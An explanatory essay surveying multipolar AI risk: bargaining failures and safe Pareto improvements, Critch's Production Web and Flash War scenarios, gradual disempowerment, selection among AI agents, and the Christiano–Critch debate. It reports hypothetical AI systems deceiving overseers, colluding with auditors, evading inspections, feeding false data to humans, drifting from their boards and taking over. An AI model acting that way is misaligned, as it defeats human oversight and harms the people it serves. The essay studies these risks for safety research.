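In a 2022 essay, Clifton tests the objection by asking why rational agents might fight when all of them would prefer some other outcome. Leaving aside a few implausible cases, he finds three causes: private information that agents cannot or will not disclose, an inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination, including incompatible commitments between agents with different goals. The inability to make binding promises can lead to preventive war. If a rival will soon be much stronger, its promise not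 to exploit that strength may be worthless, so attacking now can look like the better choice.

Advanced AI could do much to address the first two causes. Two systems might let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only the information needed for a deal. This would let a system prove its strength without revealing a weakness that its rival could attack. The two systems might also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

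Clifton gives three reasons why these methods might not be enough. Early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Even if they could build more transparent successors, a system might fall dangerously behind while doing so. And some very complex systems might be impractical to verify, because the only way to learn how willing they were to fight would be to simulate them at length.

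The third cause is harder to remove. Even if two systems are perfectly honest and can make fully binding promises, neither necessarily knows which demand the other is about to lock in. Honesty and binding promises may even make it more tempting to commit first, since a commitment is a better bargaining tool when everyone believes it. The systems can reduce the danger by agreeing that if their first demands clash, they will bargain a second time before fighting.

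The objection is therefore more persuasive for mature systems than for the first powerful ones, and much depends on whether AI systems become able to make peace before they can do irreparable damage. The centre's overview concedes that superintelligent agents "will often find ways of cooperating". But frequent cooperation would not be enough if a single failure could do irreparable damage. Some critics also fear the cooperation itself, because the systems might cooperate against people.

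In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), language models acting as buyers and sellers negotiated across 160 tasks. They usually reached an agreement, but few of their deals came close to being efficient, meaning that neither side could gain without the other losing. A Claude model did this most often, at 21.2%, compared with 14.5% for GPT-5.4, and only about 8% of either model's results were both efficient and fair. This supports the idea that reaching a good agreement is much harder than reaching any agreement. It is weak evidence about war, because a failed sale does far less harm than the outcomes in simulations of military crises.

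### Changing how a conflict is fought

If some bargaining will fail, the parties can try to make failure less harmful. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can demand the desert or hold back, and can send an army or only its leader. If both send armies to demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts whose choice it cannot predict.

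The parliaments could instead tell both commissions to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions would then face a choice with the same structure as before and would presumably decide the same way, but a clash would now mean a disagreement between two leaders in a desert instead of a war. Each parliament's instruction has to depend on the other's, because a country that was the only one to send its army could take the territory.

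This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained originally. It is called "safe" because the guarantee holds without predicting who would have won. Oesterheld and Conitzer do have to assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

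Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give a numerical example in which two players face a game of Chicken. The players first agree what real actions and payments will follow from each result of a symbolic version of the game. They then play the symbolic version by writing down "dare" or "swerve".

| Choices | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
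|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player ranks the outcomes as before and has the same reasons to dare or swerve, but no outcome is worse for anyone. The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second would never choose this alone. Under the agreement, if the first dares and the second swerves, the second actually concedes and the first pays 3 in return. If both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, so the agreement makes a crash less likely but still possible.

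Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested such schemes on random games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made improvements much more common and larger than earlier methods did. But because payments can shift gains from one player to the other, they also tended to make the players' preferred improvements harder to reconcile. This is the approach's main theoretical weakness, since the parties have to bargain over which safe improvement to adopt if several exist.

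A related technique, the surrogate goal, gives threats a harmless target. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, and if she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to make language models behave like this in 101 scenarios. Simply instructing the model worked badly. Fine-tuning the model worked much better, as did having it detect the substitute threat, translate it into the ordinary one and respond to the translation in a separate conversation.

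The separate-conversation method also had the fewest side effects in other situations. But Oesterheld and colleagues used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the models could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, Bob's agent might answer the advertisements with its own campaign, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The researchers also did not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal. If Alice doesn't believe in it, she has no reason to change her threat.

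Agents must also want to take part. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) covers agents that do have beliefs about how the bargaining will go. According to a summary of the work, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, sufficiently transparent agents can have individual reasons to adopt strategies that guarantee each of them at least its least preferred deal. This guarantee would be most valuable where war is worse than surrender, as Torges thinks it was in 1962.

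The result depends on assumptions about what agents can verify and what they believe about rivals that refuse to join. A party protected from the worst consequences of conflict may demand more, so its rivals may refuse the arrangement. A party might also stay out to look aggressive, an obstacle the Center on Long-Term Risk lists on its *Research* page.

In a 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni accepts that AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early systems will rule them out by mistake. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This rule would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was left to approve it.

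Even a successful safe Pareto improvement protects only the parties to it. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Their safe Pareto improvement is to give up the device and each attempt an ordinary takeover instead. Both systems prefer this, but people would have to live through two attempted takeovers.

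## The case from competition that pushes humans out of control

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch sets most of his extinction stories in peacetime. Companies automate because their rivals do, and their machines trade with one another. It is the people who fail to cooperate, because they would all be safer if they slowed down together but cannot arrange it.

### A group walking to a restaurant

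Critch thinks these stories are driven by a robust agent-agnostic process, a social process that continues no matter which agents carry out its steps. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the example of a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front chooses the route, and a different person can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that if you want to keep one member away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

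Critch suspects that such a process is robust because of a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from the usual course. In a market, competition provides this feedback because slow producers lose business to fast ones. Some of these processes are useful. Critch endorses a proposal to use market-like competition to find regulatory solutions to AI risks, and he thinks it could itself become a robust process that protects society.

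### The Production Web

Critch's main story begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies use it to build management assistants, which analyze a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't use the software fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even chief executives.

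The most automated companies make deals fastest, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. Together they cover materials, construction, property, utilities and robotic factories that can build almost anything. This "production web" eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering work, including improving the management assistant. Within a few years, machines have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers have received generous retirement packages.

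People do well at first, because the web sells them many goods at very low prices. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts cannot help either, because competition law is concerned with harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices.

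By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, no one can shut down their facilities, because they are too well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then have no reason to keep people happy. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humanity dies out.

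Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers automate their own jobs before the management software arrives. In another, some banks automate too, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies are doing. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or decline. Some people ask their governments to close the web down, but that would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

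The fastest version of this scenario begins with automated bargaining programs that can hold money and make contracts. Within five months they have deals with almost every major company. One program builds free houses, which pleases the public and discourages regulation. In the second year, three programs are covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they avoid a conflict by dividing the planet among themselves.

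These versions differ in speed, in the order in which jobs disappear, and in what banks and governments do. In all of them, automation increases, human control declines, and people die out. The agreement among the three factory builders also shows that AI systems could be good at cooperating and still produce this outcome if no agreement protects people.

The stories do not show that well-aligned systems would produce the same outcome. In the stories, the companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training has shaped for good business results, and those objectives turn out to be incompatible with human survival. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that failures of this kind depend on misaligned systems. Critch also does not estimate how long it would take to make the planet uninhabitable or explain why people could not defend even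 a small part of it.

### The Flash War

Another of Critch's stories is about military competition. To deter an attack, countries A and B each build AI that monitors the other's weapons. In one version, both connect their systems directly to their arsenals, so that any perceived attack triggers all-out retaliation against the enemy and its allies. A's system then malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone.

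In the other version, human teams receive the warnings and control the weapons. Both countries have publicly instructed their teams to retaliate if they see an attack. A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams a false alarm, the team follows its instructions, and everyone dies as before. The operators would make a difference only if they recognised the false alarm or disobeyed, and the instructions are public in order to convince the enemy that they will obey.

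Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but the two countries would still be answering threats with threats. Critch treats this exchange of threats as a cause in its own right, of a kind other writers call structural risk. He thinks a slower war would give peacemakers more time, although it could still wear down the population if both sides kept building robots to hunt each other's citizens. Extinction is assumed in both versions, so the Flash War mainly illustrates how a war could start.

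### Why Critch would change the competition

If a government closed the most dangerous company in the Production Web, or if perfectly aligning its software made it less profitable, its rivals would take over its customers and the web would keep growing. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down particular systems will not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

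He concludes that the remedy is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introduce ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative. He doesn't say what level would be tolerable in any given industry, or what would convince the people involved that a new arrangement was more cooperative. His essay is mainly about problems, though he believes they are tractable.

Critch sees value in work on individual systems. The story would also end differently if all the agents had strong enough preferences against pushing people aside or killing them, and he calls the two approaches complementary and "arguably necessary". But aligning most of the agents might not help, because competition could favour the rest. He also complains that almost no technical researchers work on both existential risk and group behaviour, though he names the founding paper of cooperative AI as an important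 exception.

### How fast a small sector could take over

The speed of such a change depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. Suppose that fully automated firms produce 1% of the world's output and everyone else produces 99%. If the automated firms grow at 10% a year and the rest at 5%, the two are equal after *t* years, where

1 × 1.10^t = 99 × 1.05^t

This gives *t* = ln 99 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.05), or about 99 years. If the automated firms grow at 50% a year instead, they reach half of all output in about 13 years. Going from half to 99% takes equally long, so in the faster case the rise from 1% to 99% takes about 26 years.

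The calculation leaves out most of what people disagree about:

- Regulation: governments could tax, restrict or break up automated firms, or compete to attract them, as in one version of the Production Web.
- Demand: somebody has to buy the output. If people lose their wages, growth can continue only if automated firms sell to one another, to governments or to people with other income.
- Ownership: if people own the automated firms, the same growth makes those people richer.
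- Control: a legislature produces very little but can close a factory, while the company that runs the electricity grid may have far more power than its share of output suggests.

It also assumes constant growth rates, although shortages of land or energy might slow the automated firms, and ordinary firms might become automated themselves. A falling share does not have to mean poverty either, because the rest of the economy is still growing. By the time the automated firms catch up, it is about 124 times its original size in the slower case and has nearly doubled in the faster one.

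### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to culture and government in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that even steady progress in AI, without a sudden leap or a coordinated power grab, could permanently deprive people of influence over their civilisation. The paper also appeared at a major machine learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In October 2026, CBS News introduced the idea to a general audience in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

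Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but more importantly because these systems depend on people. That dependence is easier to overlook because nobody has seen the systems run without people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer also earns money by working. If AI does all that work more cheaply, the money stops flowing mainly to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers want.

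The effects could begin before AI can replace people. Students who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

States depend on people for taxes, administration and security. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to a country that lives on oil revenue and can therefore give less attention to its citizens. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government has to avoid antagonising the population they come from. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, while better surveillance might let the government stop protests before they started.

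Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that destroys the communities that believe in it tends to disappear with them, which limits its harm. AI systems could keep spreading it anyway. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of machines helping to preserve culture. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody and sometimes hostile personality known as "Sydney". News stories and social media posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, though the actual harm was small.

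The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably while their share of economic and political influence shrinks, as in the growth example. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because the economy no longer maintains the supply chains they depend on. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

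They do not expect one system to fix the problems in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but it makes people dependent on the state just as the state stops depending on them for taxes. Companies that have grown rich through AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow richer.

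Their proposed remedies include measuring human influence, limiting the influence of AI, and strengthening democratic institutions. They also suggest AI delegates to represent people's interests, and tools for collective bargaining. Limits on AI would cost money, so a country that adopted them alone might fall behind. The authors think success would depend on international coordination, and they say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

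Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of this is, but they quote a 2024 essay in which Critch put the "additional" chance of extinction from a gradual handover at 50%, with most of it falling between 2030 and 2040. That figure is his personal judgement. The historical comparisons are evidence that governments and companies neglect people they do not need. They are weaker evidence that everyone could lose influence at once, since even an oil state has a human elite.

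### Natural selection among AI systems

Competition might also change the AI systems themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential systems will probably be selfish, meaning that their behaviour helps their own designs spread at the expense of others. They could be selfish in this sense without intending to be, like a cuckoo that lays its egg in another bird's nest.

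Natural selection requires variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how quickly variants spread. AI agents could meet all three conditions. They differ because companies adapt them to different tasks, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers choose some agents more often than others. Hendrycks compares an agent whose rule is "never break the law" with one whose rule is closer to "don't get caught". The less scrupulous agent has more options, so it can always do at least as well as the other and will sometimes do better.

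Unscrupulous agents can spread with only a small advantage. If they start as 1% of agents, and companies copy them 10% more often than the others in each generation, they make up half the population after about 48 generations. Hendrycks thinks AI generations might eventually take minutes. But if inspectors remove more than one in eleven unscrupulous agents in each generation, their share falls.

Mohseni (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only as long as something reliably penalises the misaligned ones. The penalties could come from monitors, developers who retire a bad system, or customers who abandon it.

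Selection can also work in people's favour. One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser, and users abandoned Internet Explorer because it was slow, unstable and insecure. Customers can reward good behaviour in the same way when they can see it. But Hendrycks points out that appearing useful also helps a product spread, so the danger is greatest where people cannot easily tell whether a product is useful or only looks it. He accepts that worldwide coordination could restrain the competition, and recommends careful design of AI systems' motivations, limits on their actions, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

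### Would owners and voters keep control?

The most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues is based on the fact that machines usually belong to somebody. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but expects some of them to keep owning capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital. If AI systems do earn wages, they may have little to save, because they are easy to copy and competition could push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on. Governments could also tax AI income heavily.

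Davidson expects a dangerous concentration of power, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but he doubts that everyone would lose control. He guesses that universal disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He also objects that handing decisions to AI need not be a loss, since a well-aligned system might serve people better than they could serve themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

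In the discussion below Davidson's essay, Kulveit replies that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. He points to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Early kings had a lot of say over customs revenue and could spend it, but today the king has little more than his title in the authority's name. A co-author adds that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve.

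Another commenter points out that British kings did not lose power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. This history may therefore resemble a violent AI takeover more than a gradual loss of influence. It still shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it.

Davidson's other main argument is that the most powerful people would see the danger and stop it. Only a few dozen people lead the dominant countries and AI companies. If they had solved alignment, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would deal with one another often enough for cooperation to be in their interest, as it can be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

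One of the paper's authors gives two reasons for doubt. Cooperation usually requires bargaining over how to divide the gains, so the same difficulties that could lead AI systems into war could also prevent their owners from slowing down together. Some leaders might also accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for leaving everything to their AI systems afterwards. Each leader who did so would put pressure on the others, because those who refused might lose power before they could benefit from being patient.

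The two sides also mean different things by alignment. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, until its officials merely approve what the systems decide. Davidson asks why the officials would not notice this and change the systems' goals. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that suitably correctable AI systems would solve the problem. On the other side, *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* describes eight ways people might permanently lose power even if they had superhuman advisers that were not scheming against them and knew how to make AI systems that could be shut down.

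Davidson himself tries to build a better version of the argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and people adopt ideologies that excuse what competition rewards. Countries cannot verify one another's AI systems without revealing their own secrets, so they fail to agree on a joint project. Davidson finds this "more convincing than I expected", but he still considers it a smaller danger than AI systems that deliberately seek power. He also thinks that people could respond as the problem emerged. They would lose that chance if, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, the problem weakened the institutions they would use to respond.

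Voters are another possible safeguard. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on companies run by AI agents, accepts that such companies might come to control much of the economy. But it argues that people would still elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could redistribute the companies' wealth to people who had lost their jobs. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit calls this kind of argument a shell game. States can regulate economies, and culture can influence states, but each of these systems would need people less than before. Relying on one system to correct another puts more strain on whichever has to keep people in power. His reply is a persuasive case against relying on elections alone, though it does not show that a state would ignore its voters as soon as it could do so without harming itself.

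Mohseni's model makes the dispute more exact and addresses the economist Robin Hanson's hope that people could live on income from their property under laws that everyone accepts. Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands, so people need only a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Suppose an AI with all the resources and full human support could produce 100, but produces 80 if it gives people their fifth. An AI that could produce only 70 without human labour and institutions gains by sharing, even if it cares nothing for people, while one that could produce 90 without them does better by keeping everything.

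Once the AI needs no human help, people in this example can secure their fifth only if they can credibly threaten to destroy more than 20 of the 100. The same amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of output as the AI grows more capable, so the threat weakens. People then depend on the AI caring about them. Even a peaceful and efficient bargain could leave them worse off than before AI existed, because bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed.

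Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that AI will become less dependent on people. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, people may keep their leverage. Mohseni also models AI as a party with its own goals. If AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it, and the result looks more like the concentration of power that Davidson predicts.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as including feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, although societies interpret what is happening to them and people organise against it. This is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues explain at length why protest and regulation might fail, but they say less about how a successful backlash might develop. Jedlička expects the mere anticipation of very advanced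 AI to cause major social upheaval, possibly before the technology arrives. The future he describes is therefore less predictable than a steady decline, but not necessarily safer.

This is an existential risk only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that depending on AI does not by itself mean they have none. The automated police and soldiers in Kulveit and colleagues' account therefore matter more to the existential claim than the economic figures. A population with no wages could still overthrow a government that needed human soldiers, but it might not be able to overthrow one with automated forces.

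## The objection that aligning each system would be enough

Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, think that stories like the Production Web mainly show why each AI system must do what its own user wants. Christiano argues that the disaster in the story would not happen if every machine did so. He still thinks AI progress could cause or worsen many existential risks other than misalignment. In 2021 he told AXRP, an AI safety podcast, that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10–20% worse in expectation, and that this is less than half of the total by which humanity will fall short of its potential.

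### What an aligned company would do

In the comments on Critch's 2021 essay, Christiano asks what a well-aligned company would do at each step of the story. Its shareholders expect dividends to spend on things like homes and security, and they expect to be able to replace a bad chief executive. An aligned company could automate everything, trade as fast as its rivals and still pay its shareholders. If the directors worried, the software running the company would explain what was happening. If food or oxygen ran short, the company would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories. Christiano cannot see where the goal of benefiting shareholders would disappear if all the machines had it.

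Critch worries that organisations that only want to grow will overtake those that spend money on people. Christiano thinks this would happen extremely slowly. He estimates that if people reinvest 99% of their income on average, someone who reinvests only 95% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the person becomes about 10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900 times richer, and their share falls by only 31%. Christiano thinks that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost very little in such an economy. He assumes that nobody seizes the person's property, and accepts that theft or war could do far more damage than slow growth.

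Critch replies that directors might give up control deliberately. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to stop holding them. It warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

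Christiano considers this software misaligned, because a system that keeps its owners happy for now while drifting away from what its owners really want is what alignment researchers are trying to prevent. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warns that even 99.99% reliability is not enough over a million actions. That is alarming if a single mistake can cause the disaster, but companies can recover from most mistakes, and an honest system would help correct them.

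### Where Christiano and Critch agree

Both men think that the world would be better if people reached mutually beneficial deals more often, and that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any extinction scenario. They also agree that AI could make cooperation easier or harder, so trying to make it easier can be worthwhile even for someone who cares only about preventing extinction.

Christiano reads Critch's essay as saying that cooperation itself is the problem, and he disagrees. He thinks every failure story contains some other problem that people would like to cooperate to solve. In the Production Web, that problem is misaligned software. Better cooperation would help, but researchers could also work on the software directly. Critch says he does not hold the view that Christiano rejects. His closest view is that "failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem", and he thinks the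 solution requires being good at both cooperation and alignment.

Critch also denies that cooperation differs fundamentally from other ways of making people more capable. Christiano thinks all such improvements, including cooperation, help people deal with problems but also bring future problems closer, because human activity causes most of those problems. On balance, Christiano prefers improving cooperation to giving people bigger brains, but would rather give people and institutions more accurate beliefs. Critch agrees, with the tentative reservation that some beliefs are self-fulfilling, as when two countries each expect the other to cheat and therefore both cheat.

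Critch and Christiano disagree mainly about whether coordination among AI systems differs in kind from coordination among people, in a way tied to existential risk. Critch says it does. Christiano expects reasonably aligned systems to face much the same problems as people, so he would generally rather improve existing institutions than study multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error while interacting. Critch thinks Christiano underestimates how much technical research could help those institutions, and gives the example of smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Smart contracts show that a technical idea can change how people cooperate, but because people can use them too, they are weak evidence that AI systems face a different kind of problem.

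### Critch's low score for multi-agent research

Critch had his own doubts about multi-agent reinforcement learning. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he rated ten fields by how much new work in them would help prevent an existential catastrophe. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | Score out of 10 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
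| Accountability | 8 | Drug companies must follow strict rules when they handle dangerous viruses, but AI companies face no similar rules for dangerous software. |
| Interpretability | 8 | Institutions cooperate more easily if they can understand one another's AI systems. |
| Computational social choice | 7 | Algorithms that combine many people's preferences could help people govern an economy that moves too fast for them to monitor. |
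| Fairness | 6 | People fight less when they are treated fairly. |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | Researchers have to think about real people's needs and weaknesses. |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | Researchers concentrate on accidents more than on harm that several parties cause together. |
| Theory of agents and decisions | 3 | The theory is important, but people could also misuse it. |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | Companies would mostly use it to run fleets of fast-moving machines. |
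| Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | Companies would mostly use it to release products sooner. |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | Companies would mostly use it to sell products and advertising. |

Critch thought the most useful multi-agent projects would teach separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which might prevent conflicts that harm bystanders. But even this work could help machines cooperate and exclude people. He gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value, because its researchers see how hard it is to make a group of agents behave well.

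Critch and Christiano agree that much multi-agent research does little to prevent extinction, but Critch called alignment research "generally unhelpful" to existential safety as well, because it would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He also opposed leaving social choice to future AI systems, since people who had not studied the questions themselves could not tell whether the systems' answers were reasonable.

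Shah replied that work closely related to preference learning would help even if Critch was right about the risks. If a government banned AI systems from tricking people into thinking they are human, engineers would have to turn the ban into a training signal and make sure the systems obeyed it in unfamiliar situations. Both tasks belong to fields that Critch rated 1 out of 10. Shah's reply is persuasive because the government could not enforce the ban if nobody knew how to build a system that obeyed it.

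### How reliable is reliable enough?

Critch's low scores depend partly on how companies decide when to release a product. He told Christiano that reliability matters so much in that decision that he could treat it as roughly the only factor. Suppose companies release a system once it is 95% reliable. Research that improves reliability then leads to an earlier release, but the released system is still 95% reliable.

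Christiano thinks companies also weigh other qualities, such as speed. Suppose they score reliability and speed out of 100 and release a system when the total reaches 150. They might release one that scores 70 for reliability and 80 for speed. If research raises its reliability score to 90, they can release it with a speed score of only 60, so the public gets a safer product.

When Critch published the Production Web, Christiano said it conflicted with this earlier position. The companies in the story choose less reliably aligned software because it can do more, even though their shareholders end up with nothing. If reliability were practically the only factor, the companies would have waited.

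Critch answered that companies aim to make a system only as reliable as they need. He expects this to mean that the system reliably serves the company's own stakeholders, which is a lower standard than being safe for everyone. A delivery company's software might cut costs exactly as its owner wanted while making the streets more dangerous for other people.

This explains how a company could harm outsiders, but in the Production Web the shareholders die too. The software must therefore have passed an even easier test, such as keeping the board satisfied for now. Better alignment methods would help a board that wanted a stricter test, but not one that knew the danger and felt it could not wait. Christiano and Critch left the question open, partly because confidentiality agreements hide much of what companies plan.

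### One story with two explanations

Christiano published a similar story in 2021, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In it, machines run factories, investment funds and armies in ways that people no longer understand, so people judge the machines by their results. Early problems are easy to see. For example, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory conspires with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. Engineers respond by penalising fraud that is discovered later and by adding more cameras, audits and other checks.

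The machines learn to avoid anything that people will later recognise as a problem. Life improves, and treaties and regulations seem to work. But other machines now build the sensors and run the inspections. In the end, machines seize the data centres and feed them false images of good news, while people are dead or powerless.

Countries compete in this story too. The United States could shut down its automated factories, but it fears becoming militarily irrelevant unless China does the same. Even so, Christiano says every machine in the story is misaligned, because each one tries to produce results that look good to people afterwards. An aligned inspector would explain the danger honestly and suggest policies to avoid it. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he tells a similar story in which numerous fast, expert systems make the world hard for people to understand.

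Shah finds Christiano's 2021 story and Critch's very similar, although Christiano describes a failure of alignment and Critch a failure of coordination. He thinks both failures make the stories much more plausible, and that fixing either would make them much less plausible. Suppose there is a 40% chance of serious misalignment, and a 50% chance that people then fail to coordinate in time. The chance of disaster would be 20%, and halving either probability would reduce it to 10%.

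The choice of which failure to work on therefore depends on which is easier to reduce. Shah's best guess is that more technical research should go to alignment, though he thinks a researcher's own interests matter more than the difference between the two problems. Christiano chose his story to explore what happens if alignment is harder than he expects and society handles AI better than he expects, so the story cannot show which failure is more likely.

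### Obedience to people who accept extinction

In the 2021 discussion, Critch put the chance of involuntary human extinction from a race to the bottom between cultures at 10% or more this century, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at most at about 3%. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he estimated a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first artificial general intelligences and die out as a result, in addition to the 50% he gave to a gradual handover. The categories are not quite the same, but both later estimates are far higher.

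Critch now thinks that making AI obedient would help with much of the first danger but would not prevent the second. He expects 1–10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls successionism. Their AI systems could obey them perfectly and still help cause human extinction. Critch bases his estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he guesses that 1–10% of AI developers are comfortable with the idea. These conversations are much weaker evidence than a survey, and they do not show that such people would be allowed to act on their views.

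This answers Christiano more directly than the Production Web did, because the software can be aligned with its user. It also makes the danger depend less on failed bargaining, since some people accept the outcome. Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people, such as healthcare and farming, so that powerful businesses have a reason to lobby for human survival. He earlier worked on game theory for programs that can read one another's code, and on video games in which characters care for each other. His move into healthcare fits Christiano's view that the most useful work on coordination may not be AI research.

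A commenter on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI*, another copy of the essay, argues that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most economic and political power. They would mainly need to agree that extinction was coming and decide how to respond, and AI advisers could help with both.

### Could aligned AI solve coordination?

If alignment succeeded, people could also ask their AI systems to design better ways of cooperating. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the 2021 discussion, thought this might reduce the problem of cooperation to one of alignment. Even a selfish system would have some reason to make itself more cooperative if it thought its rivals might do the same. She considered this plausible and called for more research, but Torges thinks it would be unsafe to rely on it.

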